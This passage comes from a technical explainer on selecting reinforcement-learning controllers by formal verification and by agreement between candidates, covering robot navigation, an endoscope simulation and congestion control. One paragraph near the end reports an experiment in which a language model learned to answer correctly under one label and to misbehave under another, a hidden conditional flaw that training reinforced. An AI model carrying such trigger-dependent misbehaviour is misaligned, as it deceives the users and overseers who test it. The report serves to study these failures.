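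The paper defines this figure as the number of unstable families, and each algorithm had 52 families in total. But it also describes the cases as alternations across two properties, which would make 104 possible cases. The DDQN policies therefore lost a property in between 20% and 40% of possible cases.

Amir and colleagues find the result unsurprising because PPO limits how much the policy can change from one update to the next. Another possible reason is that PPO policies rarely violated the full-turn properties at all, so later checkpoints had few violations to introduce. The DDQN count is probably too low, because more than half of DDQN's twelve-step queries had no answer, and a lost property is missed if the later checkpoint's query is one of them.

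Every checkpoint in the pool had a high success rate, so an engineer watching only that number would not have noticed that a later checkpoint had lost a property. The last checkpoint or the one with the highest return may not be the best choice, so it makes sense to save several checkpoints from each run and verify all of them. Each verdict applies only to the exact weights the verifier checked, so any further training means running the queries again.

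How much variety extra checkpoints add to a pool depends on the algorithm. With DDQN, an earlier or later checkpoint may well get a different verdict. With PPO, the verdicts on full turns seem to change less within a run, so new seeds probably add more variety than extra checkpoints.

Corsi also considered running the verifier during training and stopping as soon as the policy passed. He found it more useful to select from saved policies, because training would otherwise have to pause for every check. With queries that run for hours, those pauses would make training much longer.

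### What the physical robot showed

Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a real Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones their method had flagged were flawed. At least some of the faults therefore appear on real hardware, and not only with inputs that no robot would ever meet. The team summarised these runs in a short video, which does not include a failure rate.

The paper illustrates how narrow such a fault can be with two nearly identical simulated scenes. In the first, the robot alternates between right and left turns and never reaches its target. The second has one more obstacle, 30° to the robot's left, which changes the lidar reading enough to get the robot out of the loop, and it drives to the target. Marzari, another co-author, uses this case in his 2026 thesis as the opening example of a robot that does well overall but fails on particular inputs.

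The study did not measure how often violations occur in ordinary driving. Corsi writes that none of the selected policies collided in an empirical evaluation, even though the verifier found collision violations in 752 of them. The faults must have been uncommon in the arenas he used, but he doesn't give the number of episodes. If a policy completes 100 episodes without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

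Conclusions from such tests also depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out. The same policy could have very different collision rates in an empty corridor and in a room full of chair legs.

Amir and colleagues also did not test whether the less conservative of the two policies that passed verification drives better than the policy with the highest simulated return. If return was unrelated to the verification results, the highest-return policy almost certainly had at least one of the six faults, since 778 of the 780 policies did. It might still have reached more targets, or reached them faster, in the arenas where the robot works. Someone would have to run both policies in the same arenas and compare their collisions, endless loops and times to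 the target.

### Random policies turned into deterministic ones

Amir and colleagues verified the PPO and Reinforce policies as deterministic, although both algorithms train policies that choose their actions randomly. If an engineer keeps the random choice after training, the deployed controller differs from the verified one, and the verification results do not fully describe it.

The loops are less serious when the policy chooses actions at random, because the robot leaves an alternating loop as soon as it picks a different action. The 214 PPO and 145 Reinforce violations therefore correspond to endless loops only in the deterministic versions. This could partly explain how so many policies with the fault reached a 96% success rate during training, when PPO and Reinforce normally choose at random and DDQN usually takes some random actions too.

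Collisions become more likely. Suppose that LEFT outscores FORWARD by 1 at some input close to an obstacle, and RIGHT scores far lower than both. The deterministic policy always turns left, so this input is no violation. With the usual exponential formula, a random policy would drive forward with probability

1 / (1 + e) ≈ 27%

An engineer who wants to keep the random choice can put a limit on this probability in the query. To keep it below one in a thousand, the better turn has to lead FORWARD by about 6.91, because e^6.91 is just over 1,000. The postcondition is then

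y₀ > y₁ − 6.91 and y₀ > y₂ − 6.91

UNSAT means that the chance of driving forward is below 0.1% at every input in the region. This test is much harder than the one in the study, and few of the study's policies would probably pass. A simpler option is to make the policy deterministic on the robot as well, then measure its success rate again.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

Amir and colleagues released their code and benchmarks in December 2022 as *Artifact for Paper* (2022), a 1.8 GB download that runs on a virtual machine. Other researchers could use it to retry the timeouts with a newer verifier, or to check the two surviving policies without a slack margin. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication, or a similar selection study with a larger pool of robot policies, so it is unclear whether the 99.7% failure rate is typical. Another robot, a different reward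 or a shorter list of properties could give a very different figure.

Newer work on robot navigation focuses on other questions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) combines training under safety constraints with a later check of which states the robot can reach. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses a probabilistic method to list the safe and unsafe parts of a policy's input region. Such lists could show which of the 752 policies that failed a collision check came close to passing and which would drive into obstacles in a wide range of situations.

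## Training the pool so that more candidates pass

A verifier can reject a policy but can't improve it, so an engineer can only choose from what training produced. The number of policies the engineer has to train depends on the yield, the share of trained policies that perform well enough and pass every mandatory property. At a yield of q, the engineer has to train about 1/q policies on average to get one that qualifies, and about 3/q for a 95% chance of at least one. That 95% chance requires about 300 policies at a yield of 1% and about 3,000 at a yield of 0.1%.

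Training with more seeds under the same recipe produces more candidates that pass but leaves the yield unchanged. To raise the yield, the engineer has to change part of the recipe, such as the reward, the situations in which the agent practises, or the structure of the network. Even if the change halves every candidate's violation rate, a strict filter still rejects them all if none reaches zero.

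### Three safe policies for a simulated endoscope

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) compared the yields of two training methods. The controllers steered a simulated endoscope tip, a 36 mm long capsule with a camera, through soft colon models based on CT scans. The capsule moved forward at a constant 3 mm per second, and the policy chose whether to turn up, down, left or right, or keep straight.

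The researchers divided the camera image into a 4×4 grid and gave the policy only the average brightness of each square, scaled to between 0 and 1. With 16 inputs, the networks were much easier to verify than ones that process every pixel.

The colon wall looks bright when it is close to the camera, while the open passage looks dark. The researchers therefore wrote four properties, one for each edge of the image. When the squares along an edge have a brightness of 0.8 to 1 and all the others are between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not steer towards that edge. The properties don't specify which other action it should take, and they don't cover an image that is bright all over, as when the capsule faces the wall head-on.

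The reward was +10 for reaching the end of the colon and −0.01 for touching the wall, with a small penalty for the remaining distance at all other times. One method was ordinary PPO. The other, Lagrangian PPO, added a limit on wall contact. The researchers trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of four colon models and kept the best 300 per method, judged by success rate and collisions. They then checked these with a verifier called VeriNet:

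| | PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Steers up towards a bright wall | 300 | 221 |
| Steers down towards a bright wall | 246 | 198 |
| Steers left towards a bright wall | 80 | 53 |
| Steers right towards a bright wall | 167 | 161 |
| Passes all four properties | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached a 100% success rate on all four colon models, so success rate would not have revealed any of these faults. Even with its limit on wall contact, Lagrangian PPO took shorter paths than PPO on three of the four models.

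Three safe policies versus none is weak evidence that Lagrangian PPO works better than PPO. If both methods were equally likely to produce a safe policy, all three would still come from Lagrangian PPO about one time in eight. The results for steering up are much more convincing, since 79 of the constrained policies passed and none of the PPO policies did. Corsi and colleagues suspect that images with a bright upper edge were rare in the PPO policies' training. For steering right, the limit on wall contact made almost no difference.

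Three constrained policies passed all four checks, whereas about ten would have if the four results had been independent. On the wheeled robot, policies that passed one collision check tended to pass the others, but here passing one check seems to have made failing another more likely. For example, a policy that tends to steer down would easily pass the check for steering up and fail the one for steering down.

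Of the 300 policies the researchers checked with the verifier, 3 (1%) were safe, but the yield per trained policy was lower. It was 3 in 5,000 (0.06%) if they trained 5,000 policies with each method, or 3 in 2,500 (0.12%) if they split 5,000 equally between the methods. Some of the policies they didn't check may also have been safe. The researchers worked only in simulation and left tests on a real endoscope for later.

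### Why a limit on average cost does not enforce a rule

Lagrangian PPO is a form of constrained reinforcement learning. The engineer defines a cost in addition to the reward, and sets a limit d on it. With J_r for the expected total reward and J_C for the expected total cost, the goal is to make J_r as large as possible while keeping J_C at or below d. The training algorithm combines the two into one expression:

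J_r − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the cost is penalized. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the whole expression, while raising λ when J_C is above d and lowering it, though never below 0, when J_C is below d. In the endoscope study, the cost was 1 for every time step in which the capsule touched the wall, and d was 500. If a policy averaged 700 steps of contact, λ would keep rising, increasing the penalty until the policy touched the wall less. Once the average fell below 500, λ would start to fall.

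J_C is an average over the situations that come up in training, whereas a property covers every input in a region. An image that comes up in one episode out of a thousand and leads to 200 steps of wall contact adds only 0.2 to J_C, which is negligible against a limit of 500. An image that never comes up adds nothing, so even a limit of zero would not train the policy to react correctly to it.

The cost in this study also didn't match the properties exactly, because a policy can steer towards a bright wall and turn away before touching it, violating a property without incurring any cost. The constrained policies still had fewer violations of all four properties, so learning to avoid contact apparently made many of them more careful in general.

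A strict limit can reduce the number of candidates that pass if it makes policies worse at the task, because policies that rarely reach their target are dropped before verification. In the 2023 study by Marzari and colleagues that introduced CROP, the method that collects properties during training, Lagrangian PPO had a mean success score of 4.0 in an unfamiliar arena, compared with 8.4 for PPO with a simple penalty for collisions.

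### Penalties and restarts aimed at violations

A more direct approach is to penalise violations of the properties themselves. A verifier would be far too slow to measure these violations throughout training, so *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* and the CROP study both estimate them by random sampling.

An ordinary collision cost is 0 until the agent crashes, so the agent has to crash many times to learn which situations are dangerous. The estimated violation can penalize the agent for what it would do in nearby situations without the agent having to enter them.

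In the CROP study, Marzari and colleagues used exact verification to measure the effect of such penalties after training. The table adds up the average violation rates for five hand-written properties:

| Training method | Moving obstacles | Fixed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions | 2.17% | 2.58% |
| Lagrangian limit on collisions | 2.03% | 2.22% |
| Penalty for violating hand-written properties | 1.83% | 1.89% |
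| Penalty for violating properties collected by CROP | 1.66% | 1.74% |

Compared with the collision penalty, CROP lowered the total by about a quarter with moving obstacles and a third with fixed ones. But every method's average for each property stayed above zero, so at least one of its ten trained policies violated that property. The study doesn't report how many policies passed all five properties, so it can't show whether the penalties increased that number.

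Another way to reduce violations is to let the agent practise in situations where it went wrong. When episodes start at random positions, the agent seldom returns to the same kind of near-collision, so it learns slowly from it. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automatically draws small boxes around the observations that preceded violations, much as CROP does. Each episode then starts in one of these boxes with probability ε, and at a random position otherwise. The value of ε falls during training, so the agent gradually returns to random starts.

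Marzari and colleagues tested ε-retrain with four training algorithms, using 50 runs per method on each task. For a navigation task, they verified the final policies in three collision-prone areas. The average violation rate was lower with ε-retrain in 10 of 12 comparisons. With PPO, it fell in all three areas, from 0.012% to 0.007%, from 0.017% to 0.011%, and from 0.59% to 0.22%. With TRPO, a related algorithm, it rose from 0.8% to 1% in one area.

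The three areas came from ε-retrain's own training runs, which gave it an advantage. In one of them, Lagrangian PPO with ε-retrain had an average violation rate of 0%. If that figure isn't rounded, all 50 policies were safe throughout that area. Results like this raise the yield of passing candidates.

ε-retrain relies on violations that occur in simulation, so it can miss faults that only a verifier would find. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues recommend using maps of a policy's unsafe regions to decide where it needs more training or data. The difficulty is that a verifier returns observations, whereas a simulator needs a complete scene. For the wheeled robot, an engineer can place obstacles at the distances in the counterexample. For the endoscope, there may be no colon that produces the brightness values in question.

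### Training on the properties that the verifier checks

Training on a property can help more policies pass without making them safer in other situations. Suppose half the policies in a pool are generally careful near obstacles, and that 20% of the careful ones and 1% of the careless ones pass a certain check. About 95% of the policies that pass are then careful, so a pass is good evidence about situations that the query doesn't cover. If training on this property raises the pass rate to 90% for both kinds, half of the policies that pass are careful, the same share as in the whole pool. UNSAT still proves the checked property, but it no longer helps identify the policies that are careful in other situations.

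The CROP study's results in the unfamiliar arena fit this concern. Policies trained on the five hand-written properties violated them less than policies trained with a penalty for collisions, and the two groups had similar success scores, 8.2 and 8.4. But the property-trained policies had an average collision cost of 84.9, compared with 2.4 for the penalty-trained ones.

Stuck robots may have affected the result, which also comes from only one arena with ten runs per method. It doesn't show how policies that passed all five checks would have behaved. The CROP policies were also trained on properties, yet they had the lowest collision cost. The problem may therefore be training on a short, fixed list, since CROP's properties covered many more situations.

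In the endoscope study, the training penalised wall contact and the verifier checked brightness rules, so the three policies that passed had not been trained on the rules they were checked against. Engineers can do the same on purpose by using some properties in training and keeping others for verification only, much as they keep test data apart from training data. Fewer policies will pass, but a pass will be better evidence that a policy is cautious in general.

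### Policies built to be easy to verify

Some candidates fail a strict filter only because the verifier runs out of time. An engineer can prevent part of this by choosing a network that is easier to analyse. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, proposed networks that divide the input space into boxes and use one linear formula in each box. After training, a program reads out the formulas, and the verifier works with those instead of the network. For one of their controllers, the formula in the box where both inputs lie between −2 and 0 is roughly

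action = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂

A linear formula reaches its largest value over the box at a corner. Here that corner is x₁ = x₂ = −2, where the action is about 7. A few such calculations replace the search through active and inactive nodes.

On the four tasks for which Tian and colleagues compare training times, their networks took 6% to 30% longer to train than ordinary ones and earned similar rewards. Verification was up to 438 times faster, and the time for one controller fell from 1,443 seconds to 3.3 seconds. But they verified how a system with known equations of motion behaves over time, so this speedup doesn't apply to queries about single decisions.

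The number of boxes can also become a problem. A task with nine inputs and three intervals per input would have 19,683 boxes. The tasks in the study needed far fewer, between 1 and 16 for the four reported in detail. Such networks help more candidates pass only by turning undecided answers into proofs, and don't by themselves make policies safer.

### When no candidate passes

The engineer should first check which properties the candidates fail. If each property is passed by some candidates, policies that pass all of them may just be rare, and it is reasonable to train more with the same recipe. The computing time needed for training and verification is hard to predict, because if none of 300 candidates passes, the true pass rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. If all the candidates fail the same property, as the PPO policies did with steering up, the recipe probably has to change.

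Retraining a promising policy on its counterexamples usually takes less time than training a new one. It requires a simulator that can start from chosen situations, and it can make the policy worse in other ways. On a power-grid task with Lagrangian PPO, ε-retrain increased the share of training steps that broke the limits, from 44% to 59%. The engineer also has to repeat every verification query after retraining.

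Repairing the weights directly avoids further training. Policy B from the earlier example drives forward when m is above 0, where

m = 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 0.5 + 0.6·ReLU(g − 0.2)

B failed because m reached 0.15 close to an obstacle. If the engineer changes the constant −0.5 to −0.65, the largest value of m in that region is exactly 0, and B passes. But the constant affects every other situation too. When the target's pull is weak (g below 0.2), B used to drive forward with more than 0.35 m of free space and now needs more than 0.425 m. In a real network the side effects are harder to foresee, so the engineer has to verify and simulate the repaired policy again. Neither the robot study nor the endoscope study tried repair, so they offer no evidence of how well it works on such controllers.

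A shield leaves the policy unchanged and replaces unsafe actions while the robot is running. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks. On one task, the five best policies completed 100 random trials without a collision, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In a presumably longer test, the same policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and no collisions with one. The shield replaced 5% to 11% of their actions, but checking every decision led to a computing overhead of 31 to 40 times.

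To reduce this overhead, Corsi and colleagues use verification to find the regions where the policy is provably safe. The robot follows the policy alone in those regions and runs the shield everywhere else. If every candidate fails, the engineer can choose the policy that enters its unproven regions least often, since the robot will then run the shield least.

A shield can be difficult to build because it needs a formal description of safe behaviour and a way to compute a safe action. According to the 2026 survey, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with discrete states, although Corsi and colleagues used a newer technique that handles continuous inputs.

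A simple rule may be enough to enforce a property of a single decision, such as "if an obstacle is within 185 mm, replace FORWARD with the better turn". The rule takes very little computation, but it can create new faults. For example, if the target is directly behind the obstacle, the rule might make the robot turn left, the policy would turn it back to face the target, and the rule would make it turn left again. The loop queries in the robot study would not detect this loop, because they cover only situations where every obstacle is at least 200 mm away.

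Relaxing the property takes the least work, but it weakens the guarantee. The engineer might shrink the input region, allow a larger slack margin, or make the property desirable instead of mandatory. This is justified if the original query included readings that can't occur or situations in which the forbidden action does no harm, but not merely because more candidates would pass. For example, raising the endoscope's brightness threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would require evidence that the wall is still far enough away at 0.85. After any such change, the engineer should run the new query on the whole pool, because policies that failed the old one may now pass.

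## Selecting by agreement between candidates

An engineer can write a property only if they know which action would be wrong. That is easy when an obstacle is 150 mm ahead of a robot, but harder for a program that decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. The program should probably send less when data goes missing, but nobody can state the right reduction for every combination of losses and delays. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to choose among policies without any rule about the right action. The same team extended the work in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024).

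This method compares the candidates with each other on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those met in training. It assumes that a policy can go wrong on such an input in many ways, while good outputs lie close together, so policies that agree are probably right. This assumption is called the Karenina hypothesis, after the first sentence of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, and is stated as "every unsuccessful decision rule is unsuccessful in its own way".

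### Measuring how far two policies disagree

The engineer first sets a range for each input, as in any precondition, so that the region covers the unfamiliar conditions. The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) of two policies is the largest distance between their outputs anywhere in this region. For policies N₁ and N₂ with one output each and a region Ψ, it is

PDT(N₁, N₂) = max |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over all x in Ψ

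Two tiny networks show why the region matters:

N₁(x) = ReLU(x)

N₂(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

N₁ and N₂ have identical outputs for x between 0 and 1. Above 1, N₁ keeps rising while N₂ stays at 1. If all training inputs lay between 0 and 1, the two would behave identically in every test under training conditions. Their PDT on the region from 0 to 3 is 2, which is the difference between their outputs at x = 3.

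To find this number with a verifier, the engineer joins the two networks side by side into one. Both halves receive the same input, and the joined network returns both outputs. The postcondition is |y₁ − y₂| ≥ α for some trial value α. SAT means that the outputs are at least α apart somewhere in the region, and UNSAT means that they never are. The engineer supplies an upper limit M on the possible distance, and a binary search does the rest. With M = 8, the search for the two tiny networks starts like this:

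| Query | α | Answer | PDT lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | UNSAT | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | SAT | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | UNSAT | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | UNSAT | 2 and 2.5 |

The joined network has twice as many hidden nodes as a single candidate, so these queries are usually harder to solve than queries about a property of one decision.

### From distances to a choice

A policy's disagreement score is the average of its PDTs with all the other candidates. In a pool of k policies,

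DS(Nᵢ) = (sum of PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) over all j ≠ i) / (k − 1)

Suppose there are three candidates, and the PDT is 0.1 for candidates 1 and 2, 0.9 for 1 and 3, and 1.0 for 2 and 3. The scores are then

- candidate 1: (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5
- candidate 2: (0.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.55
- candidate 3: (0.9 + 1.0)/2 = 0.95

The procedure removes candidate 3. This leaves the other two with only each other for comparison, and both their scores drop to 0.1. The procedure removes candidates in rounds because an outlier raises every other candidate's score as long as it is in the pool.

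Amir and colleagues removed the 25% of policies with the highest scores in each round. They calculated all the PDTs at the start, so later rounds needed no new queries. The procedure stopped after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the remaining scores were nearly equal. They also tried two other removal rules. One removed every policy above the largest gap in the sorted scores. The other applied whichever of the first two rules removed more policies.

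If the program rounds down the number of policies to remove under the 25% rule, a pool of 16 shrinks to 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3, which matches the seven rounds reported for one of the tasks. The process stops there because a quarter of three is less than one policy. All five pools in the 2024 paper ended with three survivors under this rule. The number of survivors therefore doesn't show how many good policies the pool contained, so an engineer should also check how much the last three still disagree.

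### Three control tasks

Each pool contained 16 policies that differed only in their random seed and had all earned high rewards under training conditions. The team then ran all 16 in new conditions to see which performed well, and checked whether the procedure had kept those.

In Cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole upright without leaving its platform. During training, the platform extended from −2.4 to 2.4, and the cart started near the middle. In the test, the platform extended from 2.4 to 10, or from −10 to −2.4, so every position was new. In Mountain Car, a car has to swing its way out of a valley to reach a flag. In the test, the flag was further up the hill and the car started at speed in the wrong direction.

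Aurora is a controller for Internet congestion. It receives three statistics for each of the last ten time steps, 30 inputs in all, and outputs a change in the sending rate. In training, its sending rate started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the link. In the test, it started at 2 to 8 times the capacity, on a link that could store few packets, so losses were heavy. The team trained a second pool of Aurora controllers with episodes of 400 steps instead of 50.

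| Pool | Poor in new conditions | Kept | Poor policies kept | Good policies lost | Chance for random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 11 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2% |
| Mountain Car | 4 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 18% |
| Aurora, short episodes | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6% |
| Aurora, long episodes | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 29% |

The last column gives the chance that the same number of policies, picked at random, would all have been good. Mountain Car and the second Aurora pool contained so many good policies that their results are weak evidence on their own. Cartpole and the first Aurora pool are much better evidence. In that Aurora pool, the procedure removed the four worst policies first, and Amir and colleagues report that the best one was among the three that remained. Losing good policies matters little to an engineer who needs only one, as long as the procedure keeps at least one of the best.

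The five survivors for Mountain Car are all the policies kept by at least one of the three rules. According to the appendix, the 25% rule kept policies 8, 10 and 15, and the other two rules each kept 2, 4 and 15. Three policies picked at random would all have been good 39% of the time.

Another pool contained networks trained by supervised learning, rather than reinforcement learning, to add two of their ten inputs. The training inputs ranged from −10 to 10, while the test inputs went up to 1,000. The procedure kept three of the ten networks, all of them good and one of them the best in the pool. But the team had built this pool from the five best and the five worst of 50 networks, which made it easier to sort than a pool with middling candidates.

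### The number of queries

The verifier, Marabou, ran 48,000 queries for Cartpole, 10,080 for Mountain Car and 24,000 for Aurora. Only 12 queries, all for Aurora, reached the 12-hour limit. A pool of 16 controllers has 120 pairs, so Cartpole took 400 queries per pair. The totals look more like checks of many thresholds at fixed steps than a binary search. A binary search could narrow a range of 100 to less than 1 in seven queries per pair, or about 840 queries for 120 pairs. It would take a small multiple of that if the region has several parts.

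The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool's size. The robot study's 780 policies would form 303,810 pairs, so an engineer with that many policies would first have to reduce the pool by other means.

The distance function also affects the result. For Aurora, the team used the plain difference between outputs. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, it found the largest difference among inputs where both policies push right, and the largest among inputs where both push left, then took the smaller of the two. The team's reason was that good and bad policies may differ in the direction of their push. As defined, though, this distance ignores every input where one policy pushes left and the other right. The selections were still good, but the plain difference is the better choice for an engineer who wants opposite actions to count as disagreement.

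### What the verifier proves

A sound and complete verifier proves how far the policies disagree, to within the chosen precision. The link between a low disagreement score and a good policy is a hypothesis, and Amir and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee that the selected policies are correct.

If an input has only one right output, disagreement between two candidates proves that at least one of them is off by at least half the distance between them. For example, if candidates 1 and 3 are 0.9 apart at some input, at least one of them is off by 0.45 or more, although the verifier can't determine which. Agreement doesn't prove that either candidate is accurate, because two candidates can be 0.1 apart and both be far from the right output.

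An engineer can learn more from a SAT answer by inspecting the input that comes with it. Even someone who can't write a general rule for congestion control may see that speeding up makes no sense for that input. The engineer can then write that judgement as a property for the whole pool.

Agreement with a reference policy can also extend that policy's guarantee to a candidate. If a trusted controller provably cuts its sending rate by at least 0.2 everywhere in the region, and a candidate never differs from it by more than 0.1, the candidate provably cuts its rate by at least 0.1. This guarantee depends on what the engineer knows about the reference rather than on the Karenina hypothesis.

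### Candidates that share a flaw

The premise fails if many candidates make the same mistake. Take a pool of 16 with 6 good policies and 10 poor ones, and let every good policy be 0.1 from the other good ones and 1.0 from the poor ones. If each poor policy errs in its own way, it is also 1.0 from all the other poor ones. The scores are then

- good: (5 × 0.1 + 10 × 1.0)/15 = 0.70
- poor: (15 × 1.0)/15 = 1.00

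The first round removes four poor policies, and later rounds remove the rest, even though the good ones started in the minority. Now let the ten poor policies share one flaw, so that they are only 0.1 from each other. The good policies still score 0.70, but the poor ones score

(9 × 0.1 + 6 × 1.0)/15 = 0.46

The first round removes four good policies and the second removes the last two. Nine flawed policies remain, with a low disagreement score of 0.1. When the good policies agree with one another as closely as the flawed ones do, the procedure keeps the larger group.

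Candidates that differ only in their seed are likely to share flaws, since they learned from the same reward in the same simulator. In the endoscope study, all 300 PPO policies violated the same property. Their outputs may have differed when they did so, but the shared violation is a reason not to treat separate training runs as independent checks on each other.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model first learned a mixture of two behaviours. One gives correct answers to questions that carry label A and misbehaves under label B, and the other does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A questions alone then raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%, while accuracy under label B fell from 40% to 0%. In a variant, misbehaving meant shifting the right answer by one letter, for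 example from C to D. A pool of models that had all learned this shift would agree perfectly on the wrong answers. The researchers constructed this case deliberately, so it shows that training can select such a flaw but not how often this happens to controllers.

The evidence from Amir and colleagues favours their premise, though not always by much. Among the policies that the procedure had removed, they compared the average PDT of pairs of good policies with that of pairs of poor ones:

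| Pool | Good pairs | Poor pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 8.44 |
| Mountain Car | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Aurora, short episodes | 20.67 | 26.22 |
| Aurora, long episodes | 9.32 | 25.3 |
| Addition | 180 | 299 |

The good policies disagreed with each other less than the poor ones did in all five pools, but only slightly less in the first Aurora pool. The 25% rule removed only two good policies for Cartpole, so if the figures come from that rule, the Cartpole figure of 4 is based on a single pair.

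The team also tested what happens when good policies are rare. From the 16 Mountain Car policies, it formed every possible pool with all 4 poor policies and a set number of good ones, and ran the procedure on each. The table gives the chance of getting a good policy with a random pick, from the whole pool or from the survivors:

| Good policies, with 4 poor | Whole pool | After the 25% rule | After the largest-gap rule |
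|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 2 | 33% | 54% | 63% |

The procedure helped every time, but with two good policies and the 25% rule, the engineer would still pick a poor one almost half the time. This is partly because of rounding, since a rule that stops at three survivors must keep at least one poor policy when only two are good. All these pools draw on the same four poor policies, so the table can't show what would happen if the poor ones were more alike.

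An engineer can make shared flaws less likely by training candidates with different algorithms, rewards or simulators. The candidates' outputs must then have the same meaning and scale to be comparable, which is true of changes in sending rate but not of the wheeled robot's action scores. Checking any property the engineer can write down also helps, because a verifier will find a violation even if every candidate shares it.

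### Could a cheaper search do the same?

The PDT is the largest value of a function, and there are faster ways to look for one than formal verification. A gradient search starts from some input and changes it step by step in the direction that increases the distance between the outputs. It may stop at a local peak, so it can underestimate the PDT but never overestimate it. Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with such searches and ran the selection again:

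| Pool | Search | Pairs (of 120) with the verifier's PDT | Rules that kept a poor policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short episodes | one step | 70 | largest gap |
| Aurora, short episodes | many steps | 104 | largest gap |
| Aurora, long episodes | one step | 111 | none |
| Cartpole | many steps, same-direction pushes | 56 | all three |
| Mountain Car | many steps, same-direction pushes | 38 | all three |

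The team concludes that verification is crucial to the method. This is convincing for Cartpole and Mountain Car, where the search also had to keep both pushes in the same direction and found no usable result for 47 of the Mountain Car pairs. But for Aurora, the most realistic of the three tasks, the 25% rule kept only good policies even with the crudest search.

Random sampling did better than the gradient search on Cartpole. With 1,000 random inputs per pool, the 25% rule kept the same three policies as with the verifier. Sampling also left only good candidates in the second Aurora pool and the addition pool, whichever rule the team used. It failed to remove some poor policies for Mountain Car and the first Aurora pool. A thousand inputs is a small sample for networks of this size, so the comparison may understate how well sampling can work.

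When either shortcut fails, it makes policies look more alike than they are. As with written properties, an engineer with a large pool could therefore start with quick searches and run the verifier only on the pairs that seem to agree.

The team also tried a method from uncertainty estimation, which treats low variance among several networks' outputs as a sign of confidence. It formed all 560 possible groups of three Cartpole policies and measured each group's variance on 10,000 random inputs. The group with the lowest variance included a poor policy. This test is weak evidence about the value of verification itself, because it replaced the verifier's search with random sampling and also changed the selection rule from the largest difference to variance.

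### Where agreement is the wrong measure

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution. When the wheeled robot faces an obstacle with free space on both sides, turning left is as good as turning right. If ten candidates turn left and six turn right, the six get worse scores, although nothing is wrong with them.

The same problem affects the 2024 paper's suggestion to average the survivors' outputs instead of picking one policy. The average of a left turn and an equal right turn is straight ahead, into the obstacle. The engineer would also have to verify the averaged policy separately, because it is a new controller. Averaging did work well for the addition networks, where the largest error on unfamiliar inputs was 35.6 for the average of three networks and between 56.9 and 84.8 for each network alone.

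The engineer also has to know the input region in advance. For Aurora, translating "heavy congestion" into ranges for 30 inputs takes knowledge of computer networks, and the ranges allow combinations that no real connection would produce. One such combination may give two good policies a high PDT. In some cases, the team took the ranges from simulations of the trained policies. An engineer who can simulate the new conditions can also measure the candidates' returns there directly, so the method is most useful when such a simulation is missing or covers only some of the conditions. The scores apply to every distribution of inputs within the region. The team reports that the policies it removed from the Aurora pools also did poorly under two other distributions of network conditions.

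### Later work

Faster ways of comparing two networks could shorten the selection process. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, reason directly about the difference between two networks instead of treating them as one large network. They aim to prove that a pruned network, made smaller by removing parts, still behaves like the original. Those two networks are similar node by node, but candidates trained from different seeds have unrelated weights, so the speedup for them could be much smaller.

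Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compare agents using a trained network, called a certificate, instead of agreement between the agents. They train the certificate on example routes from a planner for a few related tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle from different starting points. Its value should fall steadily as the car approaches the goal and be negative in unsafe states. They then run each agent on unseen tasks and count the states where these conditions fail. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks.

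The certificate comes from a planner's routes, so it can reveal a flaw that all the candidates share. But it requires those routes and a simulator for the new tasks, and its formal guarantee covers only the example routes. Subramanian and colleagues also compared training methods rather than policies from different seeds of one method.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested agreement-based selection independently or applied it to a physical robot. The evidence for the Karenina hypothesis in control therefore still comes from four pools of 16 small networks, all from the team that proposed it. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues classifies verification methods for finished policies by the kind of guarantee and the number of steps they cover, and has no category for comparing candidates with each other.

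## Selection by simulated return compared with selection by verification

The usual alternative to checking written properties and agreement between candidates is to deploy the policy with the highest average simulated return. This takes little effort and measures how well a policy does the whole job, whereas a verifier checks single decisions. But average return has statistical weaknesses, which matter most when the pool is large and all the candidates are good.

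### The error in an average

The simulated return is an average over n episodes. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far such an average strays from the true value, is

SE = s/√n

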